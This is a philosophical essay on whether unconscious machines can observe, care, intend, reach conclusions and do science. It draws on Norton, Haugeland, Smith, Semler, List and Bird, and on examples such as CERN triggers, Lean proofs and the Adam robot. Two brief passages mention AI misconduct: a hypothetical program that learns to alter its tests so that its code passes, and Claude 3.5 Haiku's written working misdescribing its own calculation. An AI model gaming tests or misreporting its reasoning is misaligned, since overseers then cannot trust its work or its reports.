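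In *small-e empiricism*, John Norton (2026) keeps the principle that only experience can inform us about the world, but widens "experience" to include what instruments detect and computers process. He concludes that empiricists have misunderstood where the authority of experience comes from. In his view, our senses are valuable because they connect us to things by a continuous physical process, and an instrument can provide the same connection.

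*Experience Generalized* (2025), a draft chapter of the same book, illustrates this with James Marsh's test for arsenic, published in 1836. The chemist had to notice a change in the colour of a flame and a smell like garlic. Automated analysers now identify substances without anyone looking or smelling, and they can detect hydrogen, which has no smell. If the test had provided evidence because of the chemist's sensations, replacing them with an analyser should have made the evidence worse.

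A defender of premise 2 can object that Norton has changed the meaning of "experience", and that a person still has to read the analyser's report. The objection is usually right about how people learn the result. But suppose one chemist reads the report on a screen, and a blind colleague listens to a synthetic voice reading it aloud. Their experiences have almost nothing in common, yet they have equally good evidence of arsenic, and how good it is depends on the analyser. *Theory Dependence and Observation* explains that holists about evidence apply the same standard to the senses. On their view, a perception supports nothing without background beliefs, such as the belief that perception is reliable.

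### Collisions that nobody sees

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva tests these views on a larger scale. Inside its detectors, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, typically with dozens of collisions each time. That is far more data than anyone could store, so an automatic system called a trigger decides which crossings to keep. CERN's *The CMS Trigger System for Run 3* gives these figures for CMS, one of the detectors, in the run that began in 2022:

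| Stage | Crossings per second |
|---|---|
| Produced | 40 million |
| Kept by custom electronics, which decide within about 4 microseconds | 100,000 to 110,000 |
| Kept in full by software for prompt processing | About 2,600 |
| Kept in full for processing when computers are free | About 3,000 |
| Kept only as a short summary | 22,000 to 30,000 |

CMS thus keeps a full record of roughly one crossing in 7,000. In July 2025, Trocino's *Overview of the trigger and DAQ systems in CMS* still put the rate after the first stage at 110,000 crossings a second, and the data stored at about 16 gigabytes a second. Physicists can't recover the full records of crossings that the trigger rejected. ALICE, another detector, first saves the raw data from its proton collisions. Its computers then take about three weeks to select the interesting events and delete the original data, according to CERN Courier's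 *The triggering of tomorrow* (2025). The selection software at all four main detectors now uses machine learning.

When the trigger rejects a collision, the detector has registered a signal and the trigger has distinguished it from the signals physicists want, but nobody experiences the collision or learns what happened in it. When the trigger keeps one, a physicist may eventually see it as a tiny contribution to a graph. If evidence begins with someone's experience, it begins when she sees the graph. But whether the graph is good evidence depends on what the trigger threw away. If an engineer had set a threshold wrongly, the graph might look just as clear and still mislead the physicist, who would have to check the trigger to find out.

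Machines at the collider also use readings before any person sees them. At LHCb, a detector that studies heavy quarks, computers calculate the exact alignment of the equipment from the incoming data. The alignment makes their reconstruction of collisions more accurate even if nobody looks at it. The computers then cut a million events a second to about 20,000. Someone who thinks a reading can't support a conclusion until a person sees it can credit the engineers with consciously working out why the method is reliable, but not with knowing today's alignment, which the computers got from the detector and used correctly.

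People still decide what to look for. CERN's *Triggering in ATLAS in Run 3* says that ATLAS, CMS's counterpart, selects collisions according to the priorities of its physics programme. The collider is therefore an example of what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called the hybrid scenario, in which scientists hand parts of their work to computers. *More-than-human science* contrasts this with his automated scenario, in which computers take over science completely.

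In the automated scenario, no physicist would be left to read the graph. If the collider observes only because a conscious person is at the end of the chain, then its detectors would stop providing evidence when the last physicist left, even if they worked exactly as before. On Norton's account, their connection to the collisions would be as good as ever. A machine might still learn from it, but would have to choose which collisions were worth keeping without anyone to tell it what mattered.

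## Can something that feels nothing care or intend?

Several philosophers think no computer could decide for itself which results are worth pursuing, because inquiry requires a stake in the outcome and a computer has none.

### Giving a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland complained in a 1979 essay that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lemelin (2025) quotes the line in *Haugeland's understanding* and thinks it is still true of language models.

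Haugeland gave his reason most clearly when he talked about science in a 2006 interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. Scientists put their claims at risk, because a theory rules out some results that a careful experiment could produce. Suppose a chemist's theory implies that a reaction gives off heat, but the flask gets colder. She can check the thermometer, repeat the experiment or revise the theory. If she just records the temperature and moves on, she isn't testing her theory against it. Haugeland concluded that someone who didn't give a damn about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist.

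He thought aboutness depends on this too, because a claim is about something only if that thing can show the claim to be wrong. For Dretske and Millikan, the standard of correctness comes from learning or natural selection, but Haugeland thought thinkers have to hold themselves to it. This usually means working to resolve conflicts between theory and observation, but occasionally it means giving up the theory. A scientist who does that may lose her sense of professional identity.

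This is a good argument that an inquirer must respond when theory and observation conflict, but it doesn't show that the inquirer has to feel anything in doing so. If a program repeats a surprising measurement, rules out a faulty sensor and changes its model, it has done what the careless chemist failed to do. Haugeland would object that the program was only following its instructions, but that objection is about responsibility rather than feeling.

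Haugeland also argued in his 1979 essay that understanding language requires caring. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* retells his story of a friend whose pet rat, frightened by a dog, ran up the leg of her jeans. She "very sheepishly" let the jeans down to rescue it, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "stupid" and others to "bashful", so a translator has to see that she was embarrassed to choose the right one. Haugeland thought that seeing this required a sense of self that could itself suffer embarrassment.

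A reply from 1990, *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?*, argues that a system might understand this kind of personal involvement without simulating the processes behind it, and could in any case simulate the involvement without having it. Lemelin concedes that language models now cope with most of the ambiguities that Haugeland listed as obstacles, but he denies that caring is just one more ability. He thinks it changes what the other abilities are, so a model that translated the story perfectly still wouldn't have read it. On this view, Haugeland's claim gives no reason to expect a machine to choose the wrong German word.

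### Reckoning, judgment and the pebble in the shoe

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith developed Haugeland's idea in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He says computers do "reckoning", which means they manipulate representations that make sense to us without understanding what the representations are about. "Judgment" requires knowing the difference between a representation and the world, and correcting the representation when it doesn't match the world.

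One of his examples, which drossbucket (2022) quotes in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, concerns a USB stick. Someone tells a computer to copy a file to the stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts. The computer copies the file to the trickster's stick, because it can't distinguish the stick its user meant from whatever is in the slot.

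An engineer could fix this case by making the computer check the stick's serial number. The trickster might then forge the number, but a forged stick could fool a person too. A better test is what happens after the swap is discovered. A person who cared about the file would try to get it back. A computer might also search its records, warn the owner and block the stolen copy, and then it is harder to say what Smith would find missing. The blogger, who admires the book, is also unsure whether "judgment" names a specific mechanism or something closer to wisdom. Smith certainly doesn't mean an emotion, since the summary of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment* describes judgment as "dispassionate", though grounded in ethical commitment.

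In *Rage against the machine*, Alva Noë, another American philosopher, argues that people have concerns because they are always irritated and disoriented by something. A pianist, for example, has to adapt her hands to an instrument that somebody else designed, and her music comes partly from struggling with it. People also argue about what words mean, and change the language by doing so. Computers, he says, make moves in games that people care about, but they have no concerns of their own and invent no new games.

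The discovery of Neptune supports part of this. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated. This troubled two astronomers enough that they worked out where an undiscovered planet would have to be, and observers then found Neptune. A program that merely stored the discrepancy would have found nothing, but a program might prioritize an unexplained error and keep returning to it until it found a cause. Noë would say that the error doesn't bother the program. He would be right if being bothered is a feeling, but the search for Neptune didn't require that feeling, only the persistence.

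Noë also argues in a different direction from premise 2, saying that without disturbance there would be no goals, no care "and so, yes, no consciousness". That would make disturbance necessary for consciousness, but it doesn't show that only conscious things can be disturbed. Someone who grants that computers are unconscious could still ask whether anything disturbs them.

### Experience, life and commitment

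*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) places Haugeland and Smith in a tradition of criticism inspired by Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who saw care as fundamental to human existence. It describes commitment as staking oneself on a project or a relationship with no guarantee that it will work out.

Arguments in this tradition tend not to distinguish between experience, life and commitment. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is alive and has something to lose, but it presumably feels nothing and has committed itself to nothing. A man watching clouds has experiences but no stake in where the clouds go. It is harder to say whether there can be commitment without experience. A company may honour a contract after everyone who signed it has retired, but the company consists of conscious people.

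Haugeland and Smith require commitment, and Noë takes the idea of irritability from biology. None of them shows that experience is necessary, so a defender of premise 2 has to add that commitment requires experience. If life were the requirement, it wouldn't matter whether a robot or a plant was conscious.

The extra step looks easy because the word "care" has two senses. Caring can be a feeling, such as worry, hope or disappointment. It can also mean working steadily towards a goal, by noticing what threatens it, giving up other things for it and trying another way when the first fails. A nurse at the end of a night shift may be too tired to feel anything about her patient, yet she checks the dose twice because his kidneys are weak, while his brother sits by the bed in tears and forgets to mention an allergy. Both of them care, but the nurse's kind of caring catches the mistake.

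The nurse may well have become so careful only because she once felt something for patients. But that is how people come to be organised around a goal, and training might produce the same organisation in a machine without feeling.

### Could a Vulcan be a scientist?

The philosopher David Chalmers imagines beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, though his are more extreme. They consciously see colours and hear sounds, but they feel no pleasure, pain or anything else that feels good or bad. Chalmers uses them to ask whether such beings would matter morally, and thinks they would. They are also useful for testing whether a scientist must have feelings.

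Suppose a Vulcan astronomer finds that a comet is eleven minutes late. She feels no irritation, but she checks the clock, recalculates Jupiter's pull, spends a year looking for the error, and then publishes a correction to her own earlier paper. It would be strange to say that she isn't doing science because she felt nothing about it. If she is doing science, inquiry doesn't require caring in the sense of feeling.

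*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) gives reasons to doubt that wanting something consists in feeling drawn to it or expecting to enjoy it. A teacher who wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard need not feel anything about the marker. And if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the wanting, because a cause is separate from its effect. On a view that Semler calls popular, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. A sceptic might object that a Vulcan would have no motive to look for an error, because nothing feels better to it than anything else. This objection assumes the account of wanting that Semler gives reasons to doubt.

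The Vulcan is conscious, so she doesn't show that an unconscious being could do the same work. But she makes premise 2 harder to defend. Much of its appeal comes from the thought that nothing can matter to a being that can't suffer or be pleased. If the Vulcan cares about the comet anyway, someone defending the premise has to explain how her remaining experiences, such as seeing the blackness of the sky, enable her to care. They could instead deny that she cares, but would then have to say that she isn't a scientist or that science doesn't require caring.

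### What is it to intend something?

According to the American philosopher Michael Bratman, whose main book on the subject appeared in 1987, to intend something is to have a plan, and plans do a different job from desires. A woman in York may want to visit her sister in Leeds on Saturday and also want to stay at home. Once she intends to go, three things change:

- She has settled the matter, and doesn't reopen it every time she thinks of the sofa.
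- Her plan constrains her other choices, so she turns down a lunch in York.
- She has to work out the means, such as which train to catch and who will feed the cat.

She may reconsider if her sister falls ill, but a plan she reconsidered every minute would be useless. Semler uses this account to argue that if intending involves having a plan, it has more to do with working out means to an end than with any feeling. Some people may feel determined when they make a plan, but the woman can still intend to go to Leeds while thinking about something else.

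A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is colder than a set temperature. Somebody else chose that temperature, and the thermostat has no other options to rule out and doesn't have to work out how to reach it. It has a goal only in the sense that it reliably brings about a result.

A traditional chess program comes closer, because it works out what could follow from each move. But it usually searches again after its opponent replies. If its best line had involved moving a rook to the centre, it will abandon that line as soon as another move scores slightly higher. A human player who has decided to attack on one side of the board tends to stick to that decision, partly because she can't rethink everything each turn. Dennett's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* claims that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had beliefs and desires about the board, but even if it did,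 it could want to win without having a plan.

AI agents are language models that can use tools, such as a file store or a program for running code, over many steps. Suppose a shop asks one to move its records to a new database. The agent writes a plan to copy the customer records and then the orders. It follows the plan without reconsidering it, keeps an old table because a later step depends on it, and works out that it should make a backup.

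| | Settles what to do | Constrains later choices | Works out means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Only for the next move | Hardly | Yes, on the board |
| AI agent | Yes, when it keeps to its plan | Yes, within the task | Yes |

An agent's written plan might be misleading, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's written working was when it wrote that it was calculating a cosine. Researchers could check by changing the plan partway through the task and seeing whether the agent's later actions change to match. If they do, the plan is doing what Bratman says an intention does. The agent may lose track of such an intention or keep it only until the task ends, but a person's intention to buy milk on the way home is no more durable. Bratman was describing people, however, and phenomenal intentionality theorists will deny that the agent's plan is about the database, just as they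 would deny that the agent has beliefs.

### Paying a machine to be curious

An agent that carries out someone else's plan hasn't chosen what to investigate. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives numbers called rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. This works badly when rewards are rare. In a Super Mario game, a player has to make many moves before finishing a level and can't easily tell which of them helped (Krenn and Champion, *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, 2026). So researchers added a reward for reaching situations that the program fails to predict. Programs with this "curiosity" reward learnt to play many games without using the score.

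Imagine a robot that explores a building and predicts the temperature behind each door. Its reward is the square of its error:

reward = (observed temperature − predicted temperature)²

It expects 20 degrees everywhere. Behind the left-hand door it finds 20 degrees, so it earns nothing. Behind the right-hand door it finds 26. If it moves its prediction halfway towards what it observed after each visit, its rewards for opening that door are as follows:

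| Visit | Predicted | Observed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 26 | 36 |
| 2 | 23 | 26 | 9 |
| 3 | 24.5 | 26 | 2.25 |

The reward shrinks as the robot learns, so the robot soon gets more reward by trying a door it hasn't opened. To an observer, this looks like curiosity followed by boredom.

The method can also go wrong. Suppose a broken heater makes a third room either 14 or 26 degrees at random. The best prediction is 20, which is wrong by 6 degrees every time, so the robot earns a reward of 36 on every visit and has no reason to leave. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because a program can get stuck in front of a screen of static. People at slot machines do something similar, but a good scientist would soon conclude that there was nothing more to learn.

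A different measure, Bayesian surprise, avoids this by rewarding an observation according to how much it changes the program's beliefs. Once the robot has learned that the heater is as unpredictable as a coin toss, another reading of 26 doesn't change those beliefs, so it brings no reward.

Krenn and Champion want to turn scientists' motives into goals that a machine can compute, and they ask how close such goals come to human curiosity. They suggest that curiosity may differ from wonder, in which a person also admires what she doesn't understand. They cite the philosopher Helen De Cruz, who argued that awe and wonder help people escape familiar patterns of thought. They also ask whether a computer could reproduce the effects of these emotions or whether that requires a living body. Some scientists work harder because they know they will die, so Krenn and Champion ask whether a machine with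 a limited lifespan would explore more.

The robot has at most a crude version of curiosity's function. Its reward depends on the size of an error, so a wrong guess about a draughty corridor could bring a larger reward than a small discrepancy that refuted a law of physics. Haugeland's scientist would care more about the discrepancy. The robot lacks a way to tell which errors threaten its other beliefs, and feeling a thrill whenever it opened a door wouldn't give it one.

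### Semler on moral agency

Moral agency seems a harder case than scientific inquiry, because feelings such as sympathy and guilt are prominent in moral life. Semler asks whether a robot without consciousness could be a moral agent, which she defines roughly as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She assumes it would need access consciousness, and asks whether it could meet four further requirements without experience.

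The first is intentional action. Semler argues that beliefs, desires and intentions don't have to be felt. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything.

Moral agents also need moral concepts, such as wrongness and pain. Raffaele Rodogno argues that a person who has never felt moral emotions can't fully grasp wrongness, much as a blind person can't fully grasp red. Semler replies that this standard is too high. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people try to avoid it, how it changes their behaviour and that causing it is bad. Semler argues that this is enough for the being to know its obligations.

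A moral agent must then respond to moral reasons by noticing them, weighing them and changing its decision when they change. Carissa Véliz objects that the agent must also "feel the pull" of those reasons. Semler accepts that feelings often guide people well, but replies that fear and self-interest also mislead them, and that people sometimes do what is right without feeling any pull. Semler thinks that if we learned someone's careful moral decisions had involved no feelings, we wouldn't conclude that the person had been insensitive to reasons.

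Finally, Semler uses Alison Hills's list of abilities to describe what it takes to understand why something is wrong. The list includes following an explanation, giving it in one's own words and applying it to a similar case. None of these abilities is described in terms of feeling. Véliz answers that a moral agent needs at least some acquaintance with pleasure and pain to extend it to others. Semler points out that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they have no idea what its suffering is like.

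She concludes that consciousness isn't necessary for any of the four, and that anyone who disagrees must say exactly what consciousness contributes. She admits that her case for unconscious understanding is partly speculative, because nobody has met a being that understands morality and feels nothing. The people in her examples are all conscious of something. She is also describing what is possible in principle, and doesn't count simple chatbots as moral agents.

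Much of this carries over to inquiry, and some of it is easier to defend there. A researcher has to act on reasons, have concepts such as "control group", change her mind when the evidence changes and understand why a result follows. Understanding cruelty may require having felt pain, but understanding why a drug trial needs a control group doesn't seem to, even if the drug is a painkiller.

Phenomenal intentionality theorists won't be persuaded, however, because Semler relies on theories of belief that they reject.

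### Whose goals are they?

Noë's remark that computers have no concerns of their own suggests an objection that doesn't depend on feeling. On this view, a machine's goals belong to its designers, so its caring comes from them, just as the meaning of a word on a shopping list comes from the person who wrote it. The robot opens doors because somebody wrote a formula that rewards it for doing so.

But people don't invent their goals from nothing either. Evolution made them want food and company, and parents and teachers taught them to value honesty or the piano. If a goal has to originate with whoever pursues it, hardly anyone has goals of their own. Noë anticipates this objection. He agrees that no painter invented painting, but says that people resist what they learn, whereas computers don't.

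Haugeland similarly argues that people can refuse to follow the rules they are given, while a computer must run whichever of its programs has the highest priority. Language models do turn down requests, but he could say that they are only obeying their training over their users. He anticipates the reply that people who refuse an order for reasons of conscience are also following a higher-priority rule, and calls it "absurd, and even vile". That expresses how much he values conscience, but it doesn't explain what people do that a machine couldn't. A better answer would be that people can revise even their deepest values. Whether machines could do so depends on how they are built, and neither Noë nor Haugeland shows that such revision requires conscious experience.

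Designers also don't fully control what training produces. Suppose they reward a program for writing code that passes tests, and it learns to alter the tests. The program is then pursuing a goal its designers never wanted, so it would be odd to call it theirs.

Who chose the goal of an inquiry may not matter much. A factory owner hires a chemist to find out whether his waste is poisoning a river. She is still investigating, even though the question is his and she may have no interest in rivers. Her work would be a sham if she would have reported clean water whatever was in the samples. A machine he used instead can be judged the same way, by whether it would report poison when he hoped there was none.

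## Whose conclusion is it when a machine produces the result?

Suppose the factory owner's machine tests the river and prints "The waste is killing the fish". The page now contains a conclusion, but it doesn't follow that anyone has concluded anything. "Conclusion" can mean a proposition that some evidence supports, which is true or false. It can also mean the act of coming to accept that proposition, which happens at a particular time and may be hasty or careful. Two chemists can reach the same conclusion about the river even if one reasoned from the samples on Monday and the other misread a label on Friday.

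A correct conclusion in a machine's output doesn't show that the machine performed the act of drawing it. Enthusiasts for AI sometimes infer that it does, but by that reasoning a geometry textbook draws conclusions too. A machine's result can also be sound even if the machine can't perform the act. If the samples show poison, they show it whether a person or a machine produced the report, so sceptics are wrong to treat the result as worthless until a person has worked it out again. Premise 2 is about the act, so neither the quality of the output nor the lack of a human reader settles whether the premise is true.

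### Belief and acceptance

People often feel convinced when they reach a conclusion, but the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen separated the feeling from the act in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). In his terms, believing something is being disposed to feel that it is true. Belief comes in degrees, and people mostly can't choose it. But they can choose to accept something, which means adopting a policy of treating it, and whatever they think follows from it, as true in their reasoning, whether or not it feels true.

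In *Cognitive attitudes and values in science*, McKaughan and Elliott (2015) use an example of Keith Frankish's to show that a person can believe something without relying on it. A man believes that the gun in his desk is unloaded. Someone offers him a small sum to point it at a person he loves and pull the trigger. He can reasonably refuse to rely on his belief, because if he is wrong he could kill that person. People can also rely on a claim without having good reason to believe it, as when rescuers keep digging at a collapsed mine on the assumption that someone is alive.

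Science seems to depend more on acceptance than on belief. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, discuss the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays were particles. He thought each particle might be a positive and a negative charge bound together. Most physicists favoured pulses in the ether. But in a private letter of 1910, Bragg called his theory only "the best model to be devised at present". Two years later, an experiment that diffracted X-rays through crystals refuted it.

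Dang and Bright think Bragg was right to publish. He had used higher-energy X-rays than his main critic, Charles Barkla, and the conflict between their results helped physicists discover that the energy of X-rays depends on how they are produced. If both men had waited until they were sure, that discovery might have taken longer. The letter is weak evidence that Bragg didn't believe his theory, since someone who avoids being dogmatic may still think he is probably right. But other physicists could assess his experiments and arguments without knowing how confident he felt.

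Bragg may not have fully accepted his theory either. Hugh Lacey, whose work McKaughan and Elliott summarise, distinguishes adopting a claim (preferring it to its rivals as a guide to further research) from holding it (treating it as established). Bragg seems to have adopted his theory without holding it. Neither attitude, as Lacey defines it, requires a feeling of conviction.

### Can acceptance be unconscious?

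Cohen defined acceptance as a voluntary mental act that sets a policy for conscious reasoning. By his definitions, a machine that feels nothing can neither believe nor accept a claim, so his distinction between belief and acceptance doesn't easily explain how an unconscious machine could reach a conclusion.

There is good reason to think acceptance is deliberate. Suppose a judge tells a juror to disregard a confession. The juror still feels sure that the defendant is guilty, but she sets the confession aside and accepts that the prosecution hasn't proved its case. We can ask her why she did so, and criticise her if she did it badly. It is hard to see how she could keep her verdict separate from her feeling without knowing what she was doing.

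But knowing what one is doing might require only access consciousness. Imagine an AI agent that estimates a 99.9% chance that a shop's backup is complete. It still refuses to delete the original records, because the shop could never recover them if the backup were faulty. It keeps to this policy as the task continues, can report the policy and the reason for it, and drops it once a second check confirms that the backup is complete. The agent's estimate differs from its policy much as the man's belief about the gun differs from his refusal to fire it.

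Cohen could object, much as Haugeland did, that the agent only followed its training, but he would still need to argue that deciding has to be felt. Even people don't stay conscious of what they accept. An electrician who has decided to treat a cable as live keeps her hands away from it while she thinks about lunch. Her decision was conscious, but she now follows that policy without thinking about it.

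Other philosophers define acceptance without mentioning consciousness. *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003) quotes Mark Kaplan's suggestion that "X accepts P" means that X "would defend P were her aim to defend the truth". A chatbot that defends whatever its user has just said would not meet this standard unless it also defended the claim when trying to get things right. A machine that did might meet it, if machines can have aims at all.

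### Three scientists and a vote

A research collaboration publishes conclusions, but most people would deny that it has experiences beyond those of its members. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) tentatively argues, against the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that organised groups lack phenomenal consciousness. If List is right and groups can reach conclusions, premise 2 is false as it stands.

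"The group concluded" can't just mean that most of its members reached that conclusion, as an example adapted from *Paradoxes* shows. Three climate scientists consider p, that carbon dioxide emissions are above a certain threshold, and q, that the world will warm by at least two degrees over the next two decades.

| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scientist | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
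| Second scientist | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Third scientist | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Each scientist is consistent, but the majority opinions contradict one another, because p and "if p then q" together imply q, which the majority rejects. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the scientists agree to vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows, the group concludes q, although two of its three members reject it.

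A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose three chemists agree that a result is sound if and only if the sample was pure, the instrument worked and the calculations are right. Each doubts a different condition, so each thinks the result is unsound. But if the group votes on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the group concludes that the result is sound.

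List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem is general. No procedure can guarantee consistent answers to a set of connected questions like these if it gives every member equal weight and decides each proposition by the same rule, based only on members' opinions on that proposition. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit asks whether members should each reason to the conclusion and then vote on it, or vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow. If they vote on the premises, the group's conclusion follows from the premises the group accepted, even when hardly any member shares that conclusion.

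List and Pettit hold that a group like this can be an agent. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) describes an agent as having states that represent how things are, states that represent what it is aiming for, and the ability to act on both. List argues that we have provisional grounds for believing in group agents because social scientists can't explain the behaviour of firms and states without them. "The group concluded" can't be a summary of the three chemists' own conclusions, because none of them concluded that the result was sound. A sceptic may still be right that, for many firms, "the firm wants" is only a convenient summary of what many people do.

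### Knowledge that nobody has in mind

In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, Bird asks whether a social entity can have scientific knowledge, and he has developed an account on which it can. Pharr, in *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?*, identifies the community of semiconductor physicists as Bird's main example. On Bird's account, such a community can know something that no member knows if its members depend on one another's work, it produces claims, and its ways of filtering out false claims are reliable enough.

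In one of Bird's cases, a scientist publishes a discovery in a journal and dies. The few people who read the paper die too, or forget it. Years later, a researcher in another field finds the paper through an index and uses it. Bird thinks the scientific community knew about the discovery throughout, because the paper was available to anyone who needed it. Jennifer Lackey replies that the community was only in a position to know.

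Lackey's reply seems right about a paper that nobody would ever have found, since it would have had no more effect than the 391 on an abandoned calculator. It is less convincing about a paper that anyone who needs it can reliably find through the index. Bird also argues that a group can lack knowledge that all its members have. His example in *Knowing Science* is the story of the emperor's new clothes, in which everyone in the crowd knows that the emperor is naked but the crowd doesn't know it as a group. The crowd seems to have no way to use what its members know.

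### What if the members were machines?

The obvious reply is that every group consists of conscious people. The climate scientists understood p, consciously weighed the evidence for it and agreed to accept the result of the vote. Without the scientists, the votes would have been only marks on paper. A defender of premise 2 can therefore say that a group concludes things only because its members are conscious, even if the group itself isn't.

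This reply may explain how the premises came to mean something, but it doesn't explain who took the step from the premises to the conclusion. If a spreadsheet counts the chemists' votes and emails the outcome to a journal, nobody has consciously inferred that the result is sound, and every chemist has consciously concluded the opposite. So the defender has to say that a conclusion needs consciousness somewhere in its background but not in the thing that draws it. A computer also has that background, since conscious people built it and wrote much of the text used to train it.

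List points out that people make up a group, whereas they usually only cause a computer to exist. If we replaced the three chemists with three programs that had learnt to judge samples, instruments and sums, the procedure would be the same but no conscious being would be part of it. A phenomenal intentionality theorist would say that the votes were no longer about anything, except through the people who read them. List would see no barrier in principle, because he thinks biological, electronic and social systems can all have agency, and he calls group agents a special case of artificial intelligence.

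He considers a similar objection about moral reasoning, that an organisation can respond to reasons only because its members can. He answers that what matters is whether the organisation itself responds, however it does it. His answer doesn't show that a group of machines would respond as well as a group of people, but we could test the replacement chemists by giving them a contaminated sample and seeing whether the group withdrew its conclusion.

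### From the four-colour theorem to Lean

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of these. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions, at least one of which would have to appear in that map. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours checking that if a map containing any of these arrangements needed a fifth colour, some smaller map would too. This contradicts the assumption that the map was the smallest, so no map needs a fifth colour.

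Nobody could have followed all the computer's checks by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were therefore relying on something like an experiment. But few people would deny that Appel and Haken concluded the theorem was true, although they hadn't experienced most of the steps. The computer hadn't concluded this, because it had only checked one arrangement after another. Appel and Haken supplied the argument connecting those results to every possible map.

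Mathematicians can now write an entire proof in a form that a computer can check. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions and proofs in a formal language. Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, checks that each step follows from the rules. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that a similar program, Coq, could check in full. AI systems also write proofs for Lean to check.

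Suppose an AI system finishes a proof at three in the morning, the kernel verifies it, and nobody looks at it until nine. The theorem now has a proof, so it is a conclusion in the sense of a proposition that follows from the axioms. The kernel hasn't concluded anything in the fuller sense, because it does nothing with the theorem after checking the file. The AI system might have. If it stops looking for counterexamples, uses the theorem in its next proof and would give it up if the kernel found a gap, it treats the theorem as settled, and a functionalist can say that it reached the conclusion at three. On Cohen's view, nobody accepts the theorem before nine, when a person first looks at the proof.

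When the proof checker Lean accepts a machine's proof, a mathematician may accept the theorem without reading every step. She has then done less of the reasoning than the machine, if the machine reasoned at all. But Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, and she may notice the mistake if she knows what mathematicians wanted to prove. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, so a formal statement can cover cases that the ordinary statement leaves out. Her knowledge of the problem is a reason to have her check the statement, though a second program with the same knowledge might catch the mistake too.

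### Why journals don't accept AI authors

Journals still don't let an AI system be listed as an author. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), issued in August by the publisher of *Nature*, forbids "assigning authorship or accountability to AI systems or tools". Under the same policy, AI "must not determine conclusions, evaluations, or decisions", and authors must not present AI-generated conclusions as the work of people. The last rule presupposes that a machine can generate a conclusion, at least in the sense of a proposition.

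The publisher's reason is accountability. An earlier version of its policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, says that authorship "carries with it accountability for the work, which cannot be effectively applied to LLMs" (large language models). In *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, Purdy found that every policy he studied excludes AI authors, on the grounds that authors must have integrity, take responsibility for accuracy and answer for their decisions. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) argues more practically in its *Generative AI Policy* that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

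Machines' lack of feeling is not one of these grounds. Courts fine companies, and on List's view companies can be responsible if they can make moral judgements, have the relevant information and control what they do. He doesn't include experience as a condition. These points count against the argument that accountability depends on feeling because there is no point in punishing a thing that can't suffer. List quotes a related argument by Robert Sparrow that we can't hold a military robot responsible because we can't punish it.

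Present language models would still make poor authors. They have no money to pay a fine, and the company that runs a model may have withdrawn it by the time a reader finds a mistake. List suggests allowing autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system is fit to be held responsible or people take responsibility for it. Journals have chosen the second option. If the mathematician submits the proof from three in the morning under her own name and discloses how she got it, readers will know whom to write to about an error, but they won't be able to tell from her name who or what first concluded that the theorem was true.

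## Are AI research systems doing science?

In 2009 the computer scientist Ross King and his colleagues described a laboratory robot called Adam in *The Automation of Science*. Adam studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew many of the chemical reactions that keep yeast alive, and knew that an enzyme speeds up each one, but for some enzymes nobody knew which gene was responsible. Adam looked for the missing genes like this:

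1. It searched a database for genes that make the enzyme in other species, then for yeast genes with a similar sequence. Each match became a hypothesis.
2. Using a model of yeast's chemistry, it worked out which nutrients should affect the growth of yeast without that gene if the hypothesis was true.
3. It took a strain lacking the gene from a freezer, grew it with and without those nutrients, and measured its growth over several days.
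4. It compared the results with those for ordinary yeast and decided whether they supported the hypothesis.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. King's team confirmed its conclusions about one enzyme by hand. They also found that biologists already had strong evidence for six of the 20, but Adam's database didn't include it.

People built Adam, wrote its model of yeast and supplied its materials. They also chose the kind of question it investigated, and Adam could not have judged another question about yeast more interesting. King and his colleagues called the knowledge it produced modest but not trivial.

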